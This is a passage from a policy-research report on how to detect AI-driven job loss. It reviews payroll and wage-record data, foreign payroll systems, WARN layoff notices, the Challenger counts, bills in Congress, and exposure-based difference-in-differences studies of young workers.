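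The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but employment had shrunk. Because the rate is hires divided by employment, it can recover even when both remain below their earlier levels. Suppose an industry has 100,000 young workers and hires 20,000 a quarter, a rate of 20 percent. If employment falls to 88,000 and hires fall to 17,600, the rate is 20 percent again, despite the loss of 12,000 jobs. A warning statistic should therefore include the number of hires alongside the rate.

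Interest rates are an alternative explanation, because the Federal Reserve raised them steeply in 2022 and 2023. Tucker estimated how employment in each industry group usually responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and found that highly exposed industries are not especially sensitive on average. Applying these estimates to the actual policy changes, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment to monetary policy. That is up to about 3 points of the 12 percent fall, leaving at least 9 for other causes. The interest-rate changes also do not seem to explain how abruptly hiring fell at the most exposed firms.

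AI did not necessarily cause the rest. One of Tucker's tests compares young workers with older ones in the same industries, which removes effects shared by a whole industry. The test gives some evidence that the trends were already shifting around the start of the pandemic, perhaps because of remote work or rising education levels in exposed occupations. But even in this comparison, new jobs for young people and hiring to replace leavers dropped suddenly when ChatGPT came out.

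That suddenness counts slightly against the AI explanation. Two years after the release, employed adults were using generative AI for only about 4 percent of their working time, so few firms can have replaced new recruits with it in the first months. Some may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do. Software companies were also cutting back after their pandemic hiring boom, and the most exposed industries cluster around software and information technology (Gioino, 2026, *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*). But Tucker found the link between exposure and weaker hiring in most sectors. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) considers the study's raw patterns broadly consistent with its own findings from payroll data, though the gaps in the payroll data shrink after accounting for education.

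The study appeared in April 2026, more than three years after hiring began to fall, which was late for a warning. Most of that delay was avoidable. With a nine-month lag, state figures for the first quarter of 2023 would have been available around the end of that year, so an agency that repeated the same comparison every quarter could have reported the drop more than two years before the study came out.

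### Graduates of exposed majors

The hiring figures do not show what happened to people who were not hired. A second Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), links college graduation records to the earnings records, so it includes graduates who never find a job.

Graduates have no previous occupation, so the study gives each college major an exposure score, which is the average AI exposure of the jobs its recent graduates usually enter. If 60 percent of a major's graduates became programmers (exposure 0.8) and 40 percent became teachers (0.3), the major would score 0.6. The scores use occupations from before the change, so the change can't have affected them. Orr and colleagues then sort the majors into ten groups by score. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed, and nursing and education are among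 the least.

For the most exposed tenth, the chance of having any job in the quarter after graduation fell by 5 percentage points following ChatGPT's release, and initial earnings fell by 13 percent. On a starting salary of $60,000, that would be $7,800 a year. According to Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, the paper compares the earnings loss to that of graduating into a large recession. About half of the loss came from lower pay within the sectors that hired these graduates, and the other half came from graduates ending up in different sectors, such as restaurants and retail.

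An unemployment series would miss most of this. A computer science graduate waiting tables is employed, and the CPS would classify them as a waiter, an occupation with little AI exposure. The problem is visible only when the graduate's degree is linked to their pay.

The losses shrank as graduates spent longer in the labour market. The later cohorts also changed jobs more often, which suggests that some took a poor job first and moved on. These cohorts had not fully caught up by the end of the data.

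It is still unclear how much of this AI caused. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks it increasingly likely that AI is making things worse for people starting careers, but notes that the study cannot separate AI's share from that of other causes. Earnings in the most exposed group had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release, which fits the correction in technology hiring. Graduates who freelance or start a company have no wage record and look jobless, and computer science graduates may be more likely than nurses to do either. Because the records also omit hours, part of the 13 percent could reflect part-time work.

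Students seem to have learned about the weaker job market slowly. Gioino reports that undergraduate computer science enrolment fell by 3.6 percent in autumn 2025 and 8.4 percent in spring 2026, about three years after hiring began to fall. Several classes of students chose the subject during those years. A yearly table of first-job earnings by major would have reached some of them before they chose, and it would be a modest addition to data that the Census Bureau already links.

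### Adding occupation and hours

An enhanced wage record is an ordinary wage record with the worker's occupation, hours or work location added. States that ask employers to report occupations include Alaska, Indiana, Louisiana and Washington, and those that ask for hours include Minnesota, Oregon and Washington.

Adding occupation to the records would make the biggest difference. The CPS sample contains about 800 customer service representatives. With enhanced records in every state, an analyst could follow nearly all of the 2.8 million, track hiring and separations each quarter, and check whether those who left found similar work at similar pay. Data on hours would show whether employers were cutting shifts before they cut staff. The analyst still couldn't distinguish layoffs from resignations unless a state matched the records to benefit claims.

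The difficulty for employers is assigning occupation codes to jobs. Federal statistics sort jobs into more than 800 detailed occupations, while payroll systems use each company's own job titles. A "customer success associate" might be a customer service representative or a salesperson. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours enhanced records over a longer employer survey, accepts that matching titles to codes can be hard and costly for firms, but suggests that language models could help.

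Software could probably code the job titles, but consistency matters more than convenience in a series used to detect changes. If a company renames its 200 "support agents" as "client experience specialists" and the software gives the new title a different code, the data will show 200 customer service jobs disappearing. An update to the coding model could create the same kind of false loss across thousands of firms at once. States could guard against this by keeping the original job titles as well as the codes, and recoding earlier quarters whenever the method changes.

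State law governs what goes into wage records, so the federal government can't simply add a field. The Foundation lists three routes: a federal law requiring states to collect occupation and hours, money for states to modernise their systems, or model legislation and technical standards that states could choose to adopt. A House Appropriations Committee draft for fiscal 2027 takes the mildest route, recommending that the Department of Labor develop common data standards for enhanced records. These standards would make the states' figures comparable but would not require any state to collect them.

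Washington's legislature passed the occupation requirement in 2020, and employers began reporting in the last quarter of 2022. If the Department of Labor finished its standards by the end of 2027, and every state passed a law in 2028 and gave employers as long as Washington did, the first national data would cover late 2030. At the current lag for national tables, they would come out near the end of 2031, and the first year-on-year comparison a year later. This is an optimistic case, since all the states are unlikely to pass a law in the same year. States that start before the 2028 revision of the official list of occupations would have to recode their data.

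Waiting for all the states is unnecessary, though. The four that already collect occupations have roughly 9 million jobs between them, about 6 percent of the national total. If customer service representatives are as common there as elsewhere, these states have about 170,000 of them, or 200 times as many as the CPS sample. The four states don't represent the whole country, and Alaska's economy in particular is unusual. But a sharp fall in an occupation's employment in all four would be worth knowing about years before a national series exists.

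### Countries where employers report every payday or month

British employers report each employee's pay details to the tax authority on or before every payday. The Office for National Statistics uses these reports to count employees and publishes a first estimate two to three weeks after the month ends. If the call-centre agent had worked in Britain, the March count without her would have come out in April 2026, two months after the layoff instead of six.

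Publishing quickly makes the first estimates less reliable. Britain's first estimate for May 2025 showed a fall of 109,000 employees in a month. After late reports came in, the next release revised the fall to 25,000. An alarm set at a monthly loss of 100,000 would have gone off, and the agency would have had to withdraw it about five weeks later.

British employers report every payday, so the British data are available much sooner than the American quarterly census. Like the census, they don't include workers' occupations. The government consulted employers in 2022 about collecting occupations and decided against it. It later dropped a plan to collect more detailed data on hours.

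Employers in Denmark report monthly to a national income register, including the hours they paid for. Statistics Denmark publishes the number of employees about seven weeks after the month ends, so the same layoff would have appeared in May, after three months. That is slower than in Britain, but the register uses a personal number that also appears in education and benefit records. Researchers have also linked the register to surveys of workers' own use of AI.

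Norway comes closest to collecting the data needed for a statistic on AI-driven job loss, because its employers must give an occupation code for every job in their monthly reports. They have done this since 2015, which weakens the argument that occupation coding is too burdensome. But Norwegian employers, like those in Britain and Denmark, report to one national system. An American company with staff in 30 states files 30 sets of wage records, and moving all of them to a monthly schedule would take much more work than adding an occupation field.

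Publishing sooner from existing filings would be a cheaper improvement. Most employers file their first-quarter reports by early May, and those reports contain separate employment counts for January, February and March. A provisional table in June, limited to states with nearly complete returns, would have shown the agent's lost job after four months. Britain's revisions suggest that such a table should include a record of how far off its earlier editions were.

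## Layoff notices and employers' stated reasons

Even with faster publication, payroll figures come out months after a layoff. A WARN notice can come out before the layoff, because larger employers must announce closings and mass layoffs 60 days ahead. But few notices explain why the employer is cutting jobs. Unless the law changes to require a reason, anyone trying to identify AI layoffs has to rely on the reasons employers volunteer.

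### Which layoffs require a notice

The WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, a Cleveland Fed working paper by Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022), describes both events. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site where 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs. A mass layoff is a cut of 500 or more full-time workers at one site, or of 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the workforce there.

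The employer must tell the workers or their union, the state, and the site's local government when the first jobs will end and how many jobs it will cut. An employer that gives too little notice can owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, though the law allows shorter notice when business conditions change suddenly. Most states publish the notices daily or weekly, with company names and addresses, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Layoffs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

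The one-third rule exempts many large layoffs. A company with 1,000 support agents in one building could lay off 300 of them without giving federal notice. New York would require 90 days' notice because its lower thresholds cover layoffs of 250 full-time workers, or 25 if they make up a third of the site's workforce (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

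Remote work makes the rules harder to apply because it may be unclear which site a home-based worker belongs to. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a workers' rights organisation, said in Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* that the law dates from a time when plants had a couple of thousand workers, and that it needs updating for dispersed workforces.

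About two-thirds of US employment is in firms with at least 100 employees, but the notices cover only a small share of job losses. In 2014–2019, employers in the states that Krolikowski and Lunsford tracked filed about 2,600 notices a year, affecting 270,000 workers. That is about 1.5 percent of private-sector layoffs and discharges, and 2 percent of initial claims for unemployment insurance. Many employers don't comply with the act. Krolikowski and Lunsford cite a 2003 GAO review in which only a quarter of mass layoffs and closings fell under the act, and employers gave notice for about a third of those.

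The Fair Warning Act, which House Democrats introduced in late 2025, would extend the WARN Act to employers with at least 50 employees or a payroll of at least $2 million, according to Proskauer's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN*. The bill might produce fewer extra notices than its sponsors expect. A Cleveland Fed commentary, *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and WARN Act* (2024), found that state laws extending coverage had no discernible effect on how many workers got advance notice. New York's longer notice period did give workers more time.

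### How well notices predict job losses

Before the pandemic, almost two-thirds of layoff notices gave between 40 and 80 days' warning. Krolikowski and Lunsford add up the notices from 33 states and can calculate a first monthly total about two weeks after the month ends. If an employer gives notice on 2 March of layoffs starting on 1 May, those workers are included in the March total, which is available in mid-April, about two weeks before the layoffs start.

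Employers give the least notice when a shock surprises them. Median notice fell to seven days in September 2001 and to about zero in March 2020. Replacing staff with software takes months of planning, so layoffs caused by AI should usually come with full notice.

In the 2008–09 recession, the number of workers under notice jumped in October 2008, two months before layoffs rose sharply in JOLTS. Over the longer run, the notices track JOLTS layoffs closely at workplaces with 50 or more employees (a correlation of 0.81) and loosely at smaller ones (0.38). They also improve forecasts of the national unemployment rate more than two months ahead.

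The effects in a single state are smaller. When the number of workers under notice rises by 1,000, initial claims rise by about 270 the next month, after controlling for recent trends in claims, unemployment and employment. Private employment growth slows by about 2,100 jobs over two months. That is about twice the number of workers under notice, so the notices probably reflect wider weakness in the state's economy. This makes a rise in notices a good indicator of recession but weak evidence of AI job loss.

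One employer can also distort a month's total. United Airlines filed two notices on 1 January 2003 covering almost 20,000 workers in the Chicago area, nearly as many as all the tracked states combined reported in an average month from 2014 to 2019. And employers don't have to carry out the layoffs they announce.

According to Bloomberg Government, the Cleveland Fed counted more than 40,000 workers under layoff notice in May 2025, the most since the start of the pandemic, and just over 39,000 that October. By October, some companies had begun to blame AI for their cuts, but the totals can't show how many did.

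### The Challenger count

The figure that news reports usually quote for AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it adds up US employers' announced job cuts and sorts them by the reason given. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up from 43,994 in October. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 percent, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Employers blamed market and economic conditions for 33 percent.

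The November figure for AI was more than 16 times October's. The table shows how much the count has varied. The table's figures for 2023–2024 and for August to October 2026 come from subtracting one published total from another.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Monthly average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023–2024 | About 17,000 | Under 1,000 |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4,600 |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 16,100 |
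| August–October 2026 | About 8,700 | 2,900 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 |

The count of job cuts attributed to AI fell by four-fifths in late summer and then multiplied in a month, which AI's actual effect on jobs can't have done. The count moves this much because a few large companies dominate it. In November Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most of any industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, led the states with 15,790. Much of November's AI total may therefore come from one plan, whose job losses will be spread over about four years. Some of those posts may disappear as people retire or quit, without displacing anyone.

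Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent, partly because other cuts fell. Total cuts dropped by 41 percent, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, and government cuts alone fell by about 270,000 after an exceptional 2025. But technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than a year earlier, and insurers announced more than twice as many. Andy Challenger of the firm said consumer products makers and insurers are now citing AI too, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which credits The Hill.

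The count still records what employers say. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) makes this point and quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, who says the labour data don't show AI replacing workers en masse. The 142,393 cuts equal about 0.8 percent of the layoffs and discharges employers would make in 11 months at October's rate, so AI could have caused all of them without a visible effect on the national data. Magrini's objection therefore counts against claims of mass replacement, but it doesn't establish whether the employers in the count gave their true reasons.

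### New York's checkbox

Since March 2025, New York's WARN form has required employers to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that answer yes must name the technology. According to the National Law Review (2026), more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none reported AI. The article offers two possible explanations, that AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or that it was and companies weren't reporting it.

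The Challenger count makes the first reading hard to accept in full. It attributes about 5 percent of the job cuts announced in 2025 to AI. If the same share of the 160 New York filers had blamed AI, about eight would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough because the 5 percent is a share of jobs, and a few large companies could account for most of it. Still, none of the filers ticked the box, which suggests that employers answer a state labour department differently from how they talk to investors.

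The form's wording may also lead companies to leave the box unticked. A lawyer filling it in could reasonably decide that software "contributed" only if it had already taken over the work, while a chief executive might credit AI for savings the company hasn't made yet. Ticking the box also has no benefit for the company and could bring bad publicity.

A bill in the New York State Senate (2026) would add the disclosure to the state's WARN law and name AI. It went to the Senate's labour committee in January 2026.

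### Reporting bills in Congress

The most ambitious federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Senators Hawley and Warner. It would require publicly traded companies, federal agencies and private companies chosen by the Department of Labor to report to the department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained for reasons "substantially due" to AI, as well as jobs occupied in the previous quarter that they had decided not to refill because of AI.

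That last item would make this one of the few sources to cover workers who leave and are not replaced. It would still miss jobs that growing firms decide not to create.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end, so a layoff in mid-February would appear by the end of May. But companies would report their industry, not the occupations affected, and the bill contains no penalty for failing to report.

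A House version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 18 June. It has sponsors from both parties, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would add AI disclosures to the existing WARN notice. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses it caused, and list any retraining offered beforehand. A good-faith estimate would satisfy the law. As drafted, the requirement applies only to mass layoffs, which the WARN Act defines separately from plant closings. A company that replaced a whole call centre with a chatbot and shut the building would have to file a notice but would not have to mention AI.

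Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) covered a Senate subcommittee hearing at which Senators Banks and Hickenlooper urged support for the bill. One witness, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked the committee to set standard definitions so the figures would be comparable. The draft Great American AI Act contains the same disclosure, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026).

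| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Public companies, federal agencies and some private companies | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI, every quarter | Went to Senate committee in November 2025; House version introduced in June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Employers filing a WARN notice for a mass layoff | Type of AI, its share of the job losses, and retraining | Introduced in December 2025; subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |
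| Great American AI Act | The same | The same | Discussion draft, released in June 2026 |

None of these is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2026), a research institute's review of six bills, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Even an honest employer can struggle to do so. Suppose a company's sales fall, it has to cut 100 jobs, and it picks support agents because a chatbot can handle their work. Without the fall in sales it would have kept everyone, and without the chatbot it would have cut 100 jobs across several departments. The company could honestly attribute all of the agents' job losses to AI, or none of them. The PREPARE Act leaves the question of attribution to guidance that the Department of Labor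 would issue within 300 days.

### What employers said about work moved abroad

Until 2013 the Bureau of Labor Statistics used benefit claims to find large layoffs, then asked the employers what had caused them. According to the Bureau, this programme, called Mass Layoff Statistics, covered cases where at least 50 people from one establishment filed initial claims within five weeks and were out of their jobs for at least 31 days.

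From 2004 to 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work abroad. That is about a seventh of the 76,000 manufacturing job losses a year that researchers later linked to Chinese imports.

Some of the gap exists because the two figures measure different things. The employers' figure covers only large layoffs, while the import estimate also includes small layoffs, posts left empty and factories that never expanded. But the employers' figure includes work moved to any country by companies in any industry, while the import estimate covers only China and manufacturing.

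The Congressional Research Service stresses another explanation, that employers can't see everything that affects them. For example, a retailer might switch from an American furniture factory to a Chinese one. The American factory has moved nothing abroad, so it reports a drop in orders. The sawmill that supplied the factory then lays off workers because it has lost a customer, and the sawmill's owner may never learn that imports were involved.

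AI could spread through the economy in the same way. A call-centre company that loses a bank's contract to a chatbot would probably report a lost contract, the caterer that served its staff would report a closed call centre, and both answers would be true.

The sevenfold gap is not a sound correction factor for AI layoffs. Multiplying the Challenger count for 2026 by seven gives about a million jobs, but nobody has shown that AI's indirect effects are as large as those of Chinese imports. Employers also had little to gain from saying they had sent jobs overseas, whereas some do gain from saying they have replaced people with AI.

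### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Outside observers suspected that some employers who cited AI for layoffs in 2025 did so to look innovative, instead of giving a less flattering explanation such as slowing sales, earlier over-hiring or the effects of government policy. Critics call this "AI-washing". The Congressional Research Service notes that employers may also understate AI's role, to avoid opposition from staff or because they worry about proposals to tax AI adoption.

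The two biases don't cancel out. Which one is stronger probably depends on who is asking and what consequences the answer has, which is consistent with the contrast between the Challenger count and New York's form. A reporting law could therefore change the answers it collects. If Congress passed a tax on AI layoffs, companies that now boast about AI would have a reason to stop, and the reported number could fall while the true number rose. If reporting AI made workers eligible for help, as official certification does for workers who lose jobs to trade, unions would press employers to report more of it.

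### The case for asking anyway

Employers know whether they bought an AI system, which tasks it took over and whether they plan to refill the posts, and no other source records this. An analyst working from exposure scores has to guess at all of it. Employers' answers also point to particular workplaces and dates, which analysts can then check against other data. The California Policy Lab has already used WARN dates in this way to test its claims tracker.

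Questions about facts would probably work better than questions about causes. A WARN form could ask how many workers in each occupation were affected, and whether software had taken over any of their tasks in the past year. An employer can answer both without deciding how much of the layoff was due to AI and how much to weak business. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center made a related suggestion at the Senate hearing, to link firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages.

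Confidentiality would also help. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes totals and keeps individual employers' answers private, so a company couldn't use its answer to impress investors and would have less reason to fear publicity. The Bureau could measure the effect of confidentiality by confidentially asking New York's question to the companies that have filed notices there. If some named AI only in their confidential answers, the state would know that its public form produces an undercount.

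A revived Mass Layoff Statistics programme could ask such questions nationally. It would reach many more workers than WARN notices do. In the tracked states, the typical number of workers covered by WARN notices was about a tenth of the number who claimed benefits after mass layoffs in the old programme. It would also identify layoffs from workers' benefit claims, so it would not depend on employers filing notices.

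The interviews would be fairly cheap. If 10,000 layoffs a year met the threshold and each interview took two hours of staff time at $60 an hour, they would cost $1.2 million a year, a little more than one round of the Displaced Worker Supplement costs. States would also have to start grouping claims by establishment again, which could cost more than the interviews.

The programme would be slower than WARN notices, since the Bureau would have to wait five weeks for claims to build up and a month to confirm that the jobs were gone. It would also miss smaller cuts, so a company that replaced 20 agents with a chatbot would not be called. In California's test on six mass layoffs, about 58 percent of affected workers filed within ten weeks. At that rate, an employer would have to lay off at least 86 people at one site to generate 50 claims, and more to generate them within five weeks.

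## Separating AI from other causes of job loss

Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable, so most researchers look for AI's effect by comparing employment in the occupations most exposed to AI with employment in less exposed ones. They use the less exposed occupations as a guide to what would have happened without AI.

### The exposed-versus-unexposed comparison

The calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts one growth rate from another:

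D = (X₁ − X₀) / X₀ − (N₁ − N₀) / N₀

X is employment in the exposed occupations and N is employment in the less exposed ones. The subscript 0 marks a date before AI spread, and 1 marks a date after it did.

In an invented example, exposed occupations in a small city fall from 1,000 jobs to 950, or 5 percent, while less exposed occupations grow from 2,000 jobs to 2,060, or 3 percent. D is −5 − 3, or −8 percentage points. If the exposed occupations had also grown by 3 percent, they would have 1,030 jobs, so they are 80 short. That shortfall consists of 50 existing jobs that were lost and 30 new jobs that were never added.

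AI accounts for the 80 missing jobs only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without it. The groups can differ in size and pay, but no other cause can have made their growth rates differ. If two banks in the city merged and closed branches, the exposed group would lose teller jobs, and D would wrongly include those losses in AI's effect.

The comparison also assumes that AI does not affect employment in the less exposed group. As Meng and Chen point out, displaced workers who move into less exposed occupations make the measured decline larger. Suppose both groups start with 1,000 jobs and 50 people move from the exposed group to the other. D is then −10 points, although total employment has not changed. D can also understate job losses, because it would be zero if AI cut jobs in both groups at the same rate.

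The exposure score has to identify the occupations where employers use AI. If employers barely use it in half of the "exposed" occupations, averaging those with the rest will make any effect on employment look smaller.

### Payroll records and the 19 percent gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of this kind, uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The study covers only the firms that appear in them every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by beta, the potential exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues.

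From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups had about 89 at the end and the others had about 110. The headline gap is 19 percent because 89 is 19 percent lower than 110. With data up to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent.

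The study found no widespread displacement. Employment across all ages rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, employment rose by about 10 percent. Because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, their shortfall in exposed jobs comes to about 1 percent of total employment, which a statistic covering all ages could easily miss.

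The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, which matches the results from Anthropic and Tucker. Layoffs do not explain it, because young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job after 2022, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones.

The strongest sign that AI played a part is that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where Claude users mostly hand over whole tasks (automated use), but not where they mostly work through tasks with the model. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automated use had employment growth about 10 points lower for this age group, and less than 1 point lower for workers over 50. It is hard to see why interest rates or a technology slump would produce that pattern. Meng and Chen ran a similar test on CPS data and got a result in the same direction,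 but it was too imprecise to confirm the pattern.

The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms with more AI-exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. It fell only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, and that gap was not statistically significant. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but young workers may also have moved to firms outside the ADP sample.

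### Comparing jobs within one firm

A firm in trouble may stop hiring. If such firms employ many young people in exposed jobs, D will be negative for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. If a retailer freezes all hiring, it loses both young accounts clerks and young shelf stackers, so comparing the two groups removes the effect of the freeze.

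With this control, young workers' employment fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 11 percent in the second most exposed fifth, both relative to the least exposed fifth. Both results are statistically significant but much smaller than the gap without the control. The order also fits an AI explanation poorly, because AI would be expected to cause the biggest fall in the most exposed jobs.

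The within-firm estimate is also fragile. The first version of the study, in August 2025, put the relative decline in the most exposed fifth at about 11 percent. The team has since improved how it matches job titles to exposure scores and added some missing occupations. Applying the original rules for selecting firms to the new data gives a decline of about 5 percent, which is no longer statistically significant. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth rose from about 10 to about 12 percent under the same rules. It seems reasonable to conclude that there was a relative decline within firms, but its exact size is uncertain.

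### Interest rates, technology hiring and education

The table shows how the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other characteristics of occupations. It compares the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth, using firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
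| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms often cut hiring first when borrowing is expensive. In a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that rates affect overall employment but doubt that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Occupations that usually suffer most from rate rises, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

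The adjustment for interest rates is weaker than it looks in the table. It relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and those responses mostly reflect goods-producing industries. The 2022 rate rises may have affected software and office work differently from earlier ones. Tucker separately estimates that monetary policy accounts for up to a quarter of the decline among young workers, which seems a better guide than the near-zero effect in the table.

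The technology industry's cutbacks after its pandemic hiring boom would have hurt young programmers with or without AI. But the gap remains when technology jobs are left out. In the sample of firms followed since 2021, it is 19.3 points overall, 19.0 without computer occupations, and 16.6 without technology firms. The technology slump may still explain some local results, such as the rise in benefit claims in the San Francisco Bay Area.

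Remote work could also reduce junior hiring, because firms may prefer experienced staff when nobody is in the office to train beginners. Its effect is hard to separate from AI's because many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same calculation on ADP records and found the opposite. The link with AI exposure remained, while the link with remote work weakened. The results therefore differ because of the data, and neither dataset covers the whole workforce.

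Education is the most serious alternative explanation for the gap in the table, and adjusting for it halves the gap. In the sample of firms followed since 2021, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the basic comparison is largely between graduate and non-graduate jobs. Anything that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would therefore look like an effect of AI.

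But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Language models are good at work that draws on textbook knowledge, which is much of what college teaches. If AI reduced the demand for that knowledge, graduate jobs would decline most, and the adjustment would hide some of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range, here 9 to 18 points.

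One way to separate AI from other causes is to compare workers with similar education. Among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones lost young workers while the least exposed ones grew, which counts against an explanation based only on graduates. Among occupations with mostly graduates, employment fell overall and exposure made less difference. Meng and Chen compared only people with degrees in CPS data. They found that young graduates in exposed jobs fell about 11 percent behind when exposure was measured by the beta score, but the estimate was imprecise and another exposure score showed no decline.

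### Declines that began before ChatGPT

AI can't have caused a decline that began before employers had it. In a study first posted in January 2026, Frank and colleagues found that workers exposed to AI are usually less likely than others to become unemployed, but that this advantage began to shrink in early 2022. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became publicly available that June, but it can't explain a similar change among office staff, architects and lawyers.

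They also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened months or even a year before ChatGPT's release. However, graduates whose university syllabuses covered more of the material that language models can handle found their first jobs faster after the release. That conflicts with the losses that Orr and colleagues found among graduates of exposed majors, possibly because the LinkedIn analysis leaves out anyone who had not started a job within three years.

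Frank and colleagues found that the shrinking advantage closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Exposure appeared to raise unemployment risk sharply after ChatGPT's release, but the effect was no longer significant once they included interest rates in their model. A comparison that starts in November 2022 can therefore easily mislead. The result does not show that rates were responsible, because rates and AI use both rose after early 2022 and either one could account for much the same movement in a model.

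The ADP records also show changes before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as the pandemic shut restaurants and shops while office staff worked from home. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has fallen about 17 points since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a pandemic boom should only have returned exposed jobs to their earlier position.

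That is a good argument, but the speed of the decline is a problem for it. The loss of 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 averages a little over 5 points a year, and the loss of a further 17 points by June 2026 averages a little under 5, so the relative decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. For AI to explain the later part, its effect would have had to begin at about the time the pandemic correction ended and continue at about the same pace. This could have happened, but a single slow shift away from hiring young office workers would fit the numbers too.

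The ADP gap kept growing after ChatGPT's release, while the unemployment risk that Frank and colleagues measured levelled off. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second measure is based on benefit claims, which miss most 23-year-olds who didn't get hired.

### The 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions

Another way to test the AI explanation is to apply the same comparison to periods without generative AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, did this for the two recessions before the pandemic, using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators for 21 states. They compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in industries with high and low exposure to AI:

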